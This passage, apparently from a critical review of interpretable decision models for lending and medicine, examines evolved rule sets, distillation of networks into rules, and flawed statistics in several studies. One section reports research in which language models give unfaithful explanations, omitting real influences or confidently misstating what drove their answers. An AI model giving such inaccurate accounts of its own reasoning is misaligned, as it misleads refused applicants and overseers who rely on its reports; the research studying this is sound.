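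The most awkward reply is that the Rashomon set is a problem for readable models too. If many models are equally good, the rules that a bank prints give the reasons of only one of them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important features, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. On census data, a simple weighted formula could have a person's sex among its top three features when an ensemble of trees that made the same prediction did not, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the formula but clear the ensemble.

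Retraining can have a similar effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when two features are closely correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and also include every feature. In their lending example, income ranks first in about half of 20 training runs and debt-to-income ratio in the other half, although only the random seed changes. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theorem is about a feature's importance across a whole model, so it doesn't show how often the reasons in an individual's refusal letter would change. They suggest averaging over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the features can't be separated, but a bank that decides with one model would then be giving reasons based on the average instead of on the model it used.

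Evolutionary search also depends on random choices, so a second run could produce different rules with the same accuracy. The rules would still be the true mechanism of whichever policy the bank adopted, which is what matters under American law. But they can't show that the applicant's facts required that decision. If the second run's rules would have approved the applicant, the refusal is one of Freiesleben and colleagues' cases of conflicting models.

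### Reasons written by language models

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that banks are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values or the output of rules into prose for call-centre staff and compliance officers. It warns that the prose may be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. The bank can at least check the prose against the SHAP values or rule output. If a language model makes the decision itself and then writes its reasons, there is no separate record of what drove the answer, and researchers have to find out by experiment.

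The usual experiment is to change the case and see whether the answer changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to related questions. On the whole it does, which would be hard to account for if the explanations were pure invention. But some explanations fail. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving, then broke that principle in a related case. Other explanations omitted a feature that demonstrably affected the answer. An explanation with such an omission could give a refused applicant a true but minor reason and leave out the real one.

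Training can improve such reports. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), researchers trained models to state whether outside information, such as a user's suggestion, had changed their answer. They determined whether it had by asking the model the same question four times without the information. The training helped, but one trained model, Qwen3-8B, still made 339 errors on the test questions. Annotators examined 100 of these errors, and nothing in the wording would have alerted a reader to the mistake. When the model missed a real influence, it always stated without qualification that it had relied on nothing, and when it reported a false one, it always ended with the sentence it had learned in training, "I would not have given this answer without it".

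*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is more pessimistic about models' explanations of their own judgments. Six leading models tried to work out how old the writers of some texts were, and the researchers then revealed the right answers and asked for an explanation. In 603 sessions, the models blamed the texts or the set-up only four times. They mostly criticised themselves, sometimes for stereotyping. The researchers conclude that such explanations are more like plausible writing than a report of the process behind the judgment. That may be right, but a self-critical explanation can also be true, and the researchers didn't test whether the models judged differently after giving one.

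Written rules don't remove the problem if a language model applies them. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) tests models on cases governed by explicit rules and grades the justification separately from the decision. Models sometimes reached the correct decision with an incomplete justification. In 1,237 of these responses, the model got wrong whether a rule's condition held, and in 1,088 of those it also made another error, such as in choosing the rule or using the evidence. A bank that wants its rules to be the reasons for its decisions would therefore do better to have ordinary software apply them and use the language model only to word the letter.

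## Controlled comparisons of evolved rules and neural policies

A bank or hospital that wants readable rules needs to know how much performance it would lose by using them. The most direct way to find out is to evolve rule sets and neural networks for the same decisions, with the same search effort, and compare their performance. Shahrzad and colleagues did this for heart failure and diabetes, and concluded that explainability comes at a "minimal cost". The laboratory that developed EVOTER ran both tests, and a surrogate scored the policies, so no patient received a treatment chosen by a policy.

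### The heart-failure test

The heart-failure records cover 299 patients in Faisalabad, Pakistan. Of these, 96 (32%) died during a follow-up that averaged 130 days (Chicco and Jurman, 2020, *Machine learning can predict survival of patients with heart failure*). Shahrzad and colleagues trained a random forest on these records to estimate a patient's chance of dying, then used it as a surrogate to score policies that choose one of two interventions for each patient.

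Each neural network had one hidden layer of 16 units. Both searches kept a population of 100 policies for 100 generations, and the researchers ran each search ten times. The rule sets took more generations to reach a given score, but the final results were nearly the same. The surrogate predicted a death rate of 10.8% under the best rule sets and 10.7% under the best networks. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four (p = 0.76).

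Among 299 patients, a gap of 0.1 percentage points is about a third of one death. A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equal, but these averages are so close that any real difference on this test is probably tiny. It is much less clear that the test is at all relevant to treating heart failure.

The two "interventions", ejection fraction and serum creatinine, are measurements. Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that is pumped out with each beat. Serum creatinine is the level of a waste product in the blood, and a high level can indicate kidney trouble. A doctor can't prescribe either measurement but could prescribe a drug that improves one of them. The records don't list any treatments, so the surrogate could learn that patients with better readings died less often, but not what a drug would do. Chicco and Jurman found that these two readings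 predicted survival better than anything else in the data and were enough to predict it by themselves.

Shahrzad and colleagues don't explain how a doctor would carry out either recommendation. Presumably, a recommendation enters the surrogate as an improved reading. If so, the predicted fall in deaths from 32% to under 11% reflects how patients with healthy readings fared, not the effect of any treatment. A bank could similarly "prescribe" a high income to its loan applicants and predict fewer defaults.

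The surrogate was also weak. Its Matthews correlation, a measure on which 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.33 on patients it had not seen. If 32 of 100 patients die and a predictor flags 32 as likely to die, a correlation of 0.33 means that about 17 of the flagged patients die, as do about 15 of the others. The data may not allow a much higher correlation. *Has the Flood Entered the Basement?*, a review of machine learning in laboratory medicine, reports that Chicco and Jurman's best correlations were 0.384 with all the facts and 0.418 with the two readings alone.

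The published rule set for this task is the one the researchers cut from 47 rules to 29. On average, about four of the 29 match a given patient. Of the 29 rules, 26 recommend ejection fraction, with coefficients of at least 0.21. Two recommend serum creatinine, with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.03, and so does the default. The rules therefore reduce to a simpler policy, which chooses ejection fraction if any of the 26 rules matches and creatinine otherwise. This holds whether the program adds the coefficients or takes the largest.

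So the two creatinine rules can never change a decision, although they matched 97 and 21 patients. In effect, the policy chooses ejection fraction if any of these 26 rules matches and creatinine otherwise. It does this without checking the patient's current ejection fraction or creatinine, because the rules test only the nine other facts, such as age and smoking. A policy that always chose ejection fraction would make the same choice for every patient who matches any of the 26 rules. Its score would be a useful comparison, because if it were also about 11%, the tie between rules and networks would show only that the task was easy.

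### The diabetes test

The diabetes test is larger and involves real treatments. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, assembled the records, which cover 101,766 hospital stays at 130 American hospitals and care networks between 1999 and 2008. Shahrzad and colleagues again evolved 100 rule sets and 100 networks for 100 generations and repeated the search ten times. This time they gave the search two goals, expressed in points.

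| Goal | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Patient doesn't return | +1 |
| Readmission | Patient returns within 30 days | 0 |
| Readmission | Patient returns after more than 30 days | −1 |
| Discharge | Patient goes home | +2 |
| Discharge | Patient stays in hospital or goes to another one | −1 |
| Discharge | Patient dies | −4 |

The networks did better on both goals, with p-values of 0.0012 for readmission and 0.0327 for discharge. Shahrzad and colleagues call the rules' disadvantage "barely significant" and point out that the confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. But both differences are significant at the usual 5% level, readmission by a wide margin. If the threshold were halved to 2.5% to account for the two tests, only the readmission difference would remain significant.

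Overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equal, because the difference between their averages can still be significant. If each average has a standard error of *s*, the two 95% intervals overlap until the averages are about 3.9*s* apart, but the difference becomes significant at about 2.8*s*.

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter, so Shahrzad and colleagues may be right that the rules have a "minimal cost" in performance. P-values can't show whether the difference is that small, and the researchers show its size only as the distance between two curves of points. To support their claim, they would have to decide beforehand how large a loss a hospital could accept, such as one extra readmission per 100 patients, and then show that the plausible range for the difference stays within that limit. More search might also narrow the gap. The heart-failure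 rules needed extra generations to catch up with the networks, and the diabetes rules may not have finished improving after 100 generations.

Oddly, the points as printed penalise a late readmission more than an early one. If ten of 100 patients return within 30 days, a policy scores 90 for readmission. If the same ten return after two months, it scores 80. Strack and colleagues treated return within 30 days as the bad outcome, because funding agencies often use that limit. Shahrzad and colleagues may have swapped the two values only in print, but if the program used them as printed, both searches rewarded policies for earlier readmissions over later ones.

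The discharge points also reflect a value judgment. Compared with a return home, a death scores six points lower and a transfer to another hospital scores three points lower. A policy could therefore offset one extra death by sending home two patients who would otherwise have been transferred. A hospital might not accept that tradeoff, and it couldn't discover it by reading the evolved rules, because the points are used in the search and don't appear in the rules.

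### Judging a new policy from old records

A new policy would treat some patients differently than their doctors did, and the records don't include the outcomes of those different treatments. The surrogate's estimate of them can be badly wrong if the doctors had unrecorded reasons for their choices.

Suppose a hospital treated 2,000 patients, half of them mild cases and half severe, with either drug A or drug B. Drug B works better for both groups, but doctors gave it mostly to severe cases.

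| | Drug A: readmitted | Drug B: readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Severe cases | 50 of 100 (50%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| All cases | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) |

If the records don't show severity, a surrogate can use only the bottom row. It predicts that giving everyone drug A will lower the readmission rate from 25% to 14%. This would actually raise the rate to 30%, the average of 10% and 50%, while giving everyone drug B would lower it to 22.5%. The search would select the worse policy and report a large improvement. This would happen with both rule sets and networks, even though the rule "always prescribe drug A" is easy to read.

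If the records do show severity, an analyst can correct the estimate by giving more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for people like them. A standard formula for this is:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i)=a_i]}{e(a_i \mid x_i)}\; r_i$$

Here *n* is the number of patients, *xᵢ* is what the records show about patient *i*, *aᵢ* is the treatment the patient received and *rᵢ* is the outcome. The term in the numerator is 1 if the new policy π would have chosen the same treatment and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the probability that the doctors would give that treatment to such a patient. For "drug A for everyone", the 90 readmissions among mild cases each count 1/0.9 times and the 50 among severe cases each count 1/0.1 times. These add up to 100 plus 500, and dividing by 2,000 patients gives the correct answer of 30%.

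This correction depends heavily on the 100 severe patients who received drug A. If the doctors had never given it to a severe patient, the denominator would be zero and no formula could recover the missing outcomes. A lender has the same problem if its old policy refused every applicant of a certain kind. With 21 diabetes treatments and more than 50 facts about each patient, many combinations are bound to be rare. For example, one evolved rule prescribes metformin with pioglitazone, and its predicted benefit is only as reliable as the evidence from patients in the records who took both drugs together.

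The diabetes records are missing other important facts. Strack and colleagues found that weight was absent for 97% of the stays. The records include only the drugs patients received in hospital, not those they took before admission or after discharge, although a readmission months later may depend on what a patient takes at home. Strack and colleagues also warn that their study was not randomised and "cannot address cause and effect".

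Repeat visits may have made the surrogate look more accurate than it was. When Strack and colleagues kept only each patient's first stay and removed deaths and discharges to hospices, 69,984 stays remained. Shahrzad and colleagues used about 66,000 records for training and about 33,000 for testing, so their data must have included repeat visits. If they split the data by visit instead of by patient, the surrogate's training data could have included other visits by some of the test patients.

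These gaps make it even harder to believe the surrogate's prediction that 99% of patients would avoid readmission under the best policy. The search that found this policy started at about 29% and reached about 49% after 40 generations, presumably as averages over the population. If the surrogate is right, changing only the drugs could raise the rate from under a third of patients to nearly all of them.

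These weaknesses also affect the comparison between rules and networks. The same surrogate guided each search and then supplied the final scores. Networks can adjust their behaviour more finely than rules, so their higher scores may come from treating patients better or from exploiting the surrogate's mistakes. Scoring the finished policies with a second predictor, trained on different patients, would help to separate these explanations, although both predictors could still share errors caused by missing facts. A randomised trial would avoid that problem. Until somebody runs one, the diabetes result shows only that evolved networks scored higher than evolved rules on one surrogate. The harm to patients from using rules instead of networks could be larger or smaller than the gap in scores, or there could be none.

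### Comparison with other readable models

Classification tasks are easier to judge because the records contain the right answers. Shahrzad and colleagues compared EVOTER with decision trees, random forests and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, on four public datasets. They trained each model on a random 70% of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The table shows each model's accuracy, followed by the researchers' count of conditions for EVOTER and of decision nodes, or tests, for the others. It omits naive Bayes, which was less accurate than EVOTER on every dataset.

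| Dataset | EVOTER | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.99 (5) | 1.00 (50) | 1.00 (525) |
| Breast cancer | 0.98 (5) | 0.98 (127) | 0.99 (2,014) |
| Human activity, summary features | 0.96 (35) | 0.96 (262,143) | 0.97 (41,184,451) |
| Human activity, time series | 0.93 (61) | 0.92 (2,097,151) | 0.94 (587,779,267) |

The accuracies are close throughout. On the breast-cancer data, a difference of 0.01 in accuracy amounts to fewer than two of the roughly 168 test patients. Shahrzad and colleagues therefore emphasize size, claiming that EVOTER's models are at least ten times smaller and sometimes smaller by seven orders of magnitude.

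Some of the counts behind that claim are impossible. A decision tree sorts its training cases into end points called leaves, and each leaf holds at least one case. If every test has two outcomes, a tree has one fewer test than it has leaves. About 7,209 of the 10,299 cases in the activity data were used for training, so a tree grown on them can have at most about 7,208 tests, not 262,143.

That number is 2¹⁸ − 1, the number of tests in a tree in which every branch continues for 18 levels. The other activity tree has 2²¹ − 1 tests and the breast-cancer tree has 2⁷ − 1. Somebody seems to have measured each tree's depth and calculated the size of a full tree that deep, instead of counting the tests. Real trees are lopsided, with a few long branches and many short ones. The forest counts are impossible for the same reason, unless the two activity forests contained more than 5,700 and 81,000 trees,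 respectively.

The error carries over into the two statistics that Shahrzad and colleagues use as stand-ins for explainability. One of them, the Akaike information criterion, combines a model's size with how well it fits the data:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *L* is the likelihood of the data under the model, and a lower score is better. On the activity data with summary features, EVOTER scored 28,580 and the tree scored 552,635. The two models were equally accurate, so nearly all of that gap comes from doubling the tree's impossible parameter count. With 7,208 tests, the most it could have had, the tree would have scored about 42,800, which is at most 1.5 times EVOTER's score rather than 19 times. The other statistic, the Bayesian information criterion, penalizes each parameter more heavily, so the impossible count distorts it further.

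An arbitrary choice also affects how the criterion weighs errors against size. The models predict a class with complete certainty, so every mistake has a likelihood of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. Shahrzad and colleagues replaced the zero with 10⁻¹⁵, which makes one mistake count as much as 34.5 extra conditions. With 10⁻³, one mistake would have counted as much as about seven.

EVOTER's counts also need care, because a condition with two features, two coefficients and two exponents counts as one. For the time-series data, the researchers report that the rule sets used 142 features on average and had 61 conditions. Each condition compares at most two features, so 61 conditions can't mention more than 122, and at least one of those figures is wrong or measures something else.

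EVOTER's rule sets are still short after the counts are corrected. Five conditions are few for 98% accuracy on breast-cancer data, even if each condition is complicated. The correct tree would probably still be larger, but at most about 200 times larger on the summary-feature data, not 7,500 times. To show that evolution finds shorter models, the researchers would also have to limit the trees to a similar number of tests and measure how much accuracy the trees lost. Evolution does not always produce short rule sets, however. Kodavanti and colleagues found that using EVOTER directly to imitate neural networks produced "overly complex" rule sets.

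Across ten runs on the time-series data, an average of 88% of the features that EVOTER used were the same, compared with 6% expected from random picking. This suggests that the search was responding to real patterns, and that a second search would use mostly the same features in its reasons. It doesn't prove that decisions are stable, because two rule sets can use the same features and still treat a person differently.

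EVOTER's blood-pressure test used records from about 4,000 intensive-care patients. The evolved rules predicted 96% of the dangerous drops that came within 30 minutes, but raised a false alarm in 39% of the cases where no drop followed. The researchers give no result for a neural network on this task, so the test doesn't show whether a network would raise fewer false alarms.

### Evolved rules from other groups

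Other groups have mostly tested readable policies on games and simulated machines. A program can run each policy thousands of times, so these tests measure scores directly instead of estimating them with a surrogate. The tests are reinforcement learning problems, in which a policy makes a sequence of decisions and collects rewards.

*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves ordered lists of rules in which the first matching rule determines the action. The conditions are simpler than EVOTER's because each compares one feature with a constant, and the score includes a penalty for every condition. The paper compares these lists with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action by trial and error.

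| Task | Evolved rules: score and training time | Network: score and training time | Size of rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500.0, under 4 seconds | 500.0, 63 seconds | 1 rule, 2 conditions |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | −88.7, under 40 seconds | −108.2, 184 seconds | 5 rules, 7 conditions |
| Swing up a jointed pendulum | −75.1, under 90 seconds | −94.2, 509 seconds | 3 rules, 7 conditions |

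Higher scores are better, so the rules matched or beat the network every time. But the figures for the rules come from single or "typical" runs, with no indication of how much other runs varied. On the hill task, the network scored just above the success threshold of −110, which suggests that training stopped soon after the network reached it. A network with more training might have matched the rules.

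Shahnazari and colleagues' pole-balancing rule weakens the case that Shahrzad and colleagues made against decision trees, which struggled to copy EVOTER's cart-pole rule. Shahnazari and colleagues' rule pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its rate of rotation is above −0.30, and pushes left otherwise, which a tree with two tests can express exactly. A tree may therefore be able to balance the pole even if it copies EVOTER's solution badly.

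Redundancy hides a simple policy in their hill rules. The first rule pushes the car right if it is moving right. The fourth pushes it left if its position is below 0.60. The car's position never exceeds 0.60, so the fourth rule applies in practically every case the first three don't cover, and the fifth never has any effect. The second and third rules don't change what the car does in practice either. The five rules reduce to "push in the direction the car is already moving", or left if it is standing still. Shahnazari and colleagues describe the longer version as completely readable, and it is, but finding the policy in it takes some work.

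Earlier researchers evolved other kinds of readable policy. As Shahnazari and colleagues recount, Custode and Iacca evolved decision trees and used reinforcement learning to choose the action at each leaf. Hein and coworkers used genetic programming, which evolves formulas or programs, to find control equations. They used recorded behaviour and a learned model of the system, so their method has the same problem with old records as the diabetes test. Trees are also hard to optimise without evolution. *SPOT* (2025) explains that fitting a fixed list of situations and actions isn't enough to produce a good tree policy, because each action changes which situations the policy encounters next.

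Thoma and colleagues make a more careful comparison with a network, using their hybrid of evolved rules and an image-reading network. Each case was a row of eight handwritten digits that stood for eight yes-or-no facts. The median system answered 99.2% of test cases correctly, but the mean was 94.4% because some runs got stuck. In those runs, the network classified every image as the same digit, so one crude rule applied to every case, and the search wrongly counted the result as progress.

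Thoma and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to go straight from the images to the answer. Its median accuracy was above 98%, but some of its runs failed too, so neither approach was clearly more accurate. The ordinary network made 100 passes through the training data. The evolutionary system trained at least a dozen networks in every generation, with five passes each, so it exceeded 100 passes by the second generation. Thoma and colleagues describe this extra computation as a trade-off for interpretability.

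The task should have favoured rules, since rules generated the correct answers. Eight yes-or-no facts have only 256 combinations, so each appeared about 78 times on average in the 20,000 training cases. A network could learn the answer for every combination without finding the underlying rules. A real lender constantly sees new combinations, and this experiment doesn't show which approach would handle them better.

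In the broadest comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate large neural networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The small policies included trees, weighted sums and compact networks with as few as two units per layer. Compact networks tended to do best on classic control tasks, and trees on Atari games, where the policies received the positions of objects instead of raw pixels. The type of policy with the best balance of performance and simplicity also varied by task. It was a compact network for landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree for the game Pong.

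Making a policy simpler didn't always lower its score, and only fairly simple policies solved Pong. But on the robot tasks and Atari games, the small policies on average scored lower than the networks they imitated. The number of inputs seems to matter a great deal. Some small policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. Many loan applications are closer to Pong in number of inputs, which is mildly encouraging for readable lending policies, although a lender makes one decision at a time and can't replay it.

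A readable policy may also work on problems larger than those its designers studied. In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained neural networks to adjust the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it ran. The networks performed well but were limited to the problems they had trained on. The researchers then wrote a formula by hand to capture the pattern in the networks' choices and tuned its numbers automatically. The formula outperformed all the existing methods they tested on problems with up to 40,000 variables.

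## Distillation experiments: turning a trained network into rules

A bank that already has a good credit-scoring network can evolve a rule set to imitate it, which is a form of distillation. The search scores each rule set on how often it agrees with the network rather than with the recorded answers. The aim is to keep what the network has learned in a form people can read.

Unlike records, a teacher network can label any case, even an invented one, so the search for rules can't run out of examples. It can also smooth out chance differences in outcomes. If one of two nearly identical borrowers defaulted after an illness, their records contradict each other, but the network gives both about the same score.

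### Earlier rule extraction and policy distillation

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a 1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree from a network's answers. Ordinary trees run short of cases in their lower branches because few cases meet all the earlier conditions. TREPAN invents more cases that would reach the branch, has the network label them, and considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses the next test. On records of 303 heart patients, the network was 84.5% accurate, TREPAN's tree 81.8% and an ordinary tree 71.0%. The fidelity of TREPAN's tree, meaning the share of test patients for whom it gave the same answer as the network, was 94.1%.

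Researchers have also used evolution for this purpose since at least 2004, when Johansson, König and Niklasson published *The Truth is in There*. They evolved rules using a score that rewarded agreement with a set of networks and penalised length. The rules used advertising spending to predict whether a car brand would have a good week for public awareness. Averaged over four brands, they were at least as accurate as the networks, and Johansson and colleagues took the similar accuracy as a sign that the rules were faithful to the networks. But for Hyundai, on one measure of awareness, the rules were right in 94% of the test weeks and the networks in 74%, so the rules must have contradicted the networks in at least a fifth of those weeks. In *What's inside the black-box?*, Evans, Xue and Zhang (2019) used an evolutionary search with several goals to approximate 200-layer networks with a single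 simple tree.

A high rate of agreement isn't enough for a policy that acts repeatedly, because some mistakes cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, construct an example in which one policy copies its teacher at nearly every step and earns nothing, while another often departs from the teacher and earns almost the maximum. Their program, VIPER, therefore trains a decision tree mainly on situations where a wrong action would be costly. It gives each situation *s* the weight

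$$V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The first term is the expected reward from following the teacher, and the second is the expected reward from taking the worst available action and then following the teacher. With the loan profits used earlier, a wrong decision costs about $20 if the applicant's chance of default is 14%, and $5,300 if it is 90%.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect scores on Pong and pole balancing. They were also much easier to verify than networks. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found a situation where their tree would lose, lengthened the paddle slightly, and proved that the tree would never lose with the longer paddle.

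Distillation can lose much of a network's performance on harder tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 end points. On pole balancing, the tree scored 488 and its network 500, but on a simulated two-legged walker, the tree scored 1,815 and its network 3,917. Distilled models also aren't always readable. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), one type of distilled model kept at least 98.8% of the original models' performance, but it combines the outputs of many trees, so nobody could follow it by eye.

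### NeuroRule's method and accuracy

Kodavanti and colleagues tested distillation with EVOTER's kind of rules. They called their method NeuroRule, a name Lu, Setiono and Liu had used in the 1990s for a different way of extracting rules. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, to make yes-or-no predictions from three public datasets on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, and then distilled it into rules. None of the tasks involved choosing a treatment or deciding on a loan, so the rules copied a predictor rather than a decision policy.

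The search kept a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations. Its score for a rule set *R* was the share of the *N* cases on which *R* matched the network:

$$f(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R(x_i) = NN(x_i)]$$

For comparison, Kodavanti and colleagues also used EVOTER to evolve rules directly from the true diagnoses. To test the models on unusual patients, they held out cases with extreme values and trained only on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs for some of these splits. "Typical" patients are test cases from the middle of the data, and "unusual" patients are the held-out cases, which the paper calls out-of-distribution.

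| Dataset and split | Typical: network | Typical: EVOTER | Typical: NeuroRule | Unusual: network | Unusual: EVOTER | Unusual: NeuroRule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 89.9% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0% | 86.8% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 81.5% | 84.4% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 70.6% |

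The network was more accurate than NeuroRule's rules on typical patients in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and split, but the rules were more accurate on unusual patients in seven. In the heart-disease row, the rules were almost as accurate as the network on typical patients and gave ten more correct diagnoses per 100 unusual patients. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network learns fine details that hold only within the range of its training data, while rules are too crude to represent those details and so capture broader patterns.

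The breast-cancer results suggest that the network may have done badly at the narrow split because it had so few training examples. Its accuracy on unusual patients rose from 75.9% to 88.7% to 98.7% as the training range widened, and at the widest split it beat the rules by more than five percentage points. A patient counted as typical only if every continuous measurement was in the middle range. If the researchers applied the 80% limit to each measurement separately, it could have removed far more than 20% of patients. With ten unrelated measurements, only about 11% would remain. A hospital wouldn't normally discard so much of its data. A shortage of examples can't explain the heart-disease results, though, because there the network got worse on unusual patients as the range widened.

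*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a similar test on Californian house prices. Eshbaugh trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then trained a simple weighted formula to imitate it. The formula predicted prices better than the network in the highest-income tenth of districts but worse in the lowest-income tenth. A simple model can therefore predict better than the network it imitates on cases unlike the training data, but a bank shouldn't rely on it to do so.

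### How much shorter the rules can be

NeuroRule's breast-cancer rule sets averaged 39, 73 and 64 conditions on the three splits when the search optimized only for agreement with the network. Adding conciseness as a second goal reduced the averages to 1.5, 1.9 and 2.5. Accuracy on typical patients stayed the same or rose by about two points, and accuracy on unusual patients fell by at most 0.3 points.

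An average of 1.5 means that at least half of those rule sets had no more than one condition. One or two measurements are apparently enough to separate most malignant tumours from benign ones in this dataset. People had already turned microscope images into meaningful measurements, which may have been the harder part of the diagnosis. In 2003, Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak had also evolved short, faithful rules from a network trained on Wisconsin breast-cancer data. The dataset is therefore too easy to show whether a few rules could replace a network on a harder problem. The diabetes data are harder, but every method scored between about 68% and 75% on them, so rules had little to gain from imitating the network.

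Adding a conciseness goal also removed most of the apparent benefit of having a teacher. Without that goal, NeuroRule was more accurate than EVOTER in 15 of 18 comparisons, by up to three percentage points. With it, NeuroRule was more accurate in only 8. EVOTER's three scores for typical diabetes patients are identical in the two experiments, which suggests a copying error, but NeuroRule is still more accurate in only 7 of 15 when they are excluded. These results give a bank that wants short rules and has its own records little reason to train a network first, since it could evolve the rules directly from the records.

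The average condition counts must leave out some runs, because an average of ten whole numbers can't be 38.625 or 73.333. The paper doesn't explain the omission. With the conciseness goal, NeuroRule's rule sets were larger than EVOTER's in three of nine comparisons, although Kodavanti and colleagues write that they were consistently smaller. On diabetes at the 90% split, NeuroRule averaged 13.9 conditions and EVOTER 7.5. The researchers also chose each run's final rule set by its accuracy on typical patients, which they define as accuracy on withheld test cases. If they used those cases to choose, the scores for typical patients are somewhat too high.

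### Distilling without the original data

A bank may have a network from a vendor that won't share its training data. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated the same situation in healthcare by generating artificial patients, drawing each measurement at random between its lowest and highest recorded values. They had the network label these patients and evolved rules to match the labels. They then tested the rules on real patients.

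| Dataset and split | Typical: real inputs | Typical: invented inputs | Unusual: real inputs | Unusual: invented inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 95% | 89.9% | 82.4% | 93.3% | 88.7% |
| Heart disease, 90% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 71.2% | 70.5% | 70.6% | 69.6% |

Kodavanti and colleagues call the reduction slight. That is fair for diabetes, but for breast cancer at the 95% split, the error rate on typical patients rose from about 10% to nearly 18%.

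The likely cause is that random draws produce people who couldn't exist. A lender that sampled this way would create 20-year-olds with 30 years in their current job. The training data included no one like that, so the network's outputs for them are arbitrary, but those outputs are still targets for the search. TREPAN reduces the problem by drawing each value from its distribution in the training data, although it also ignores most of the relationships between measurements. Kodavanti and colleagues invented only as many patients as the original dataset had. A network can label millions with little computation, so a larger sample might help, but it would contain the same share of impossible people.

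### How often the rules agree with the network

The search rewards agreement with the network, but Kodavanti and colleagues report only accuracy on the true diagnoses. Two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. If the network's accuracy is *a* and the rules' accuracy is *r*, then on a yes-or-no question the share of cases where they disagree, *D*, must satisfy

$$|a - r| \;\le\; D \;\le\; (1-a) + (1-r)$$

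*D* is lowest when one model's mistakes include all of the other's, and highest when the two never make the same mistake. For typical heart patients at the 90% split, the accuracies are 88.0% and 87.6%, so *D* could be anywhere from 0.4% to 24.4%. For unusual patients, the range is 10% to 41.2%. *D* can be calculated exactly only for typical breast-cancer patients at the 80% split. The network was right about all of them, so the rules agreed with it only when the rules were also right, which was 94.7% of the time.

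This omission is common. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which extracts rules by another method, also treats the rules' high accuracy as a demonstration of fidelity. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) observes that researchers often use "fidelity" to mean agreement with the training data rather than with the network. Comparing the rules' answers with the network's would be easy, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists this as a common test. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares its simplified models with the originals case by case, to exclude those that match the originals' accuracy but get different cases right.

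### Replacing the network or explaining it

Whether disagreement between the rules and the network matters depends on which one makes the decisions. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, separates two goals that researchers often confuse: using a network to obtain accurate, readable rules, and using rules to understand a network. When the network is wrong about a case, the rules cannot match both the network and the correct answer. Zhou therefore recommends ignoring fidelity if the rules are meant to be a good model themselves, and ignoring accuracy if they are meant to explain the network. By this standard, the ten-point gain on unusual heart patients is a reason for a hospital to replace its network with the rules, but it counts against using them to explain the network.

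If the rules replace the network, they are the actual basis for each decision. The bank can retire the network and should judge the rules by their results. High fidelity to the network doesn't guarantee good results. In a test on medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh trained a weighted formula to imitate a network and measured fit on a scale where 1 is perfect. The formula's fit was 0.92 to the network but only 0.67 to the actual costs, compared with 0.78 for a formula trained directly on the costs. A replacement may also copy the biases of the model it imitates. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), which distils language models' knowledge into decision trees, warns that the trees inherit the models' biases.

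If the network still makes the decisions, the rules are a post-hoc explanation. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions and its rules agree with the network on 95% of them. In the other 500 cases, the rules lead to a different outcome from the network's. If the network refused an applicant whom the rules would approve, the rules contain no reason for the refusal, but the lender must still state the actual reason.

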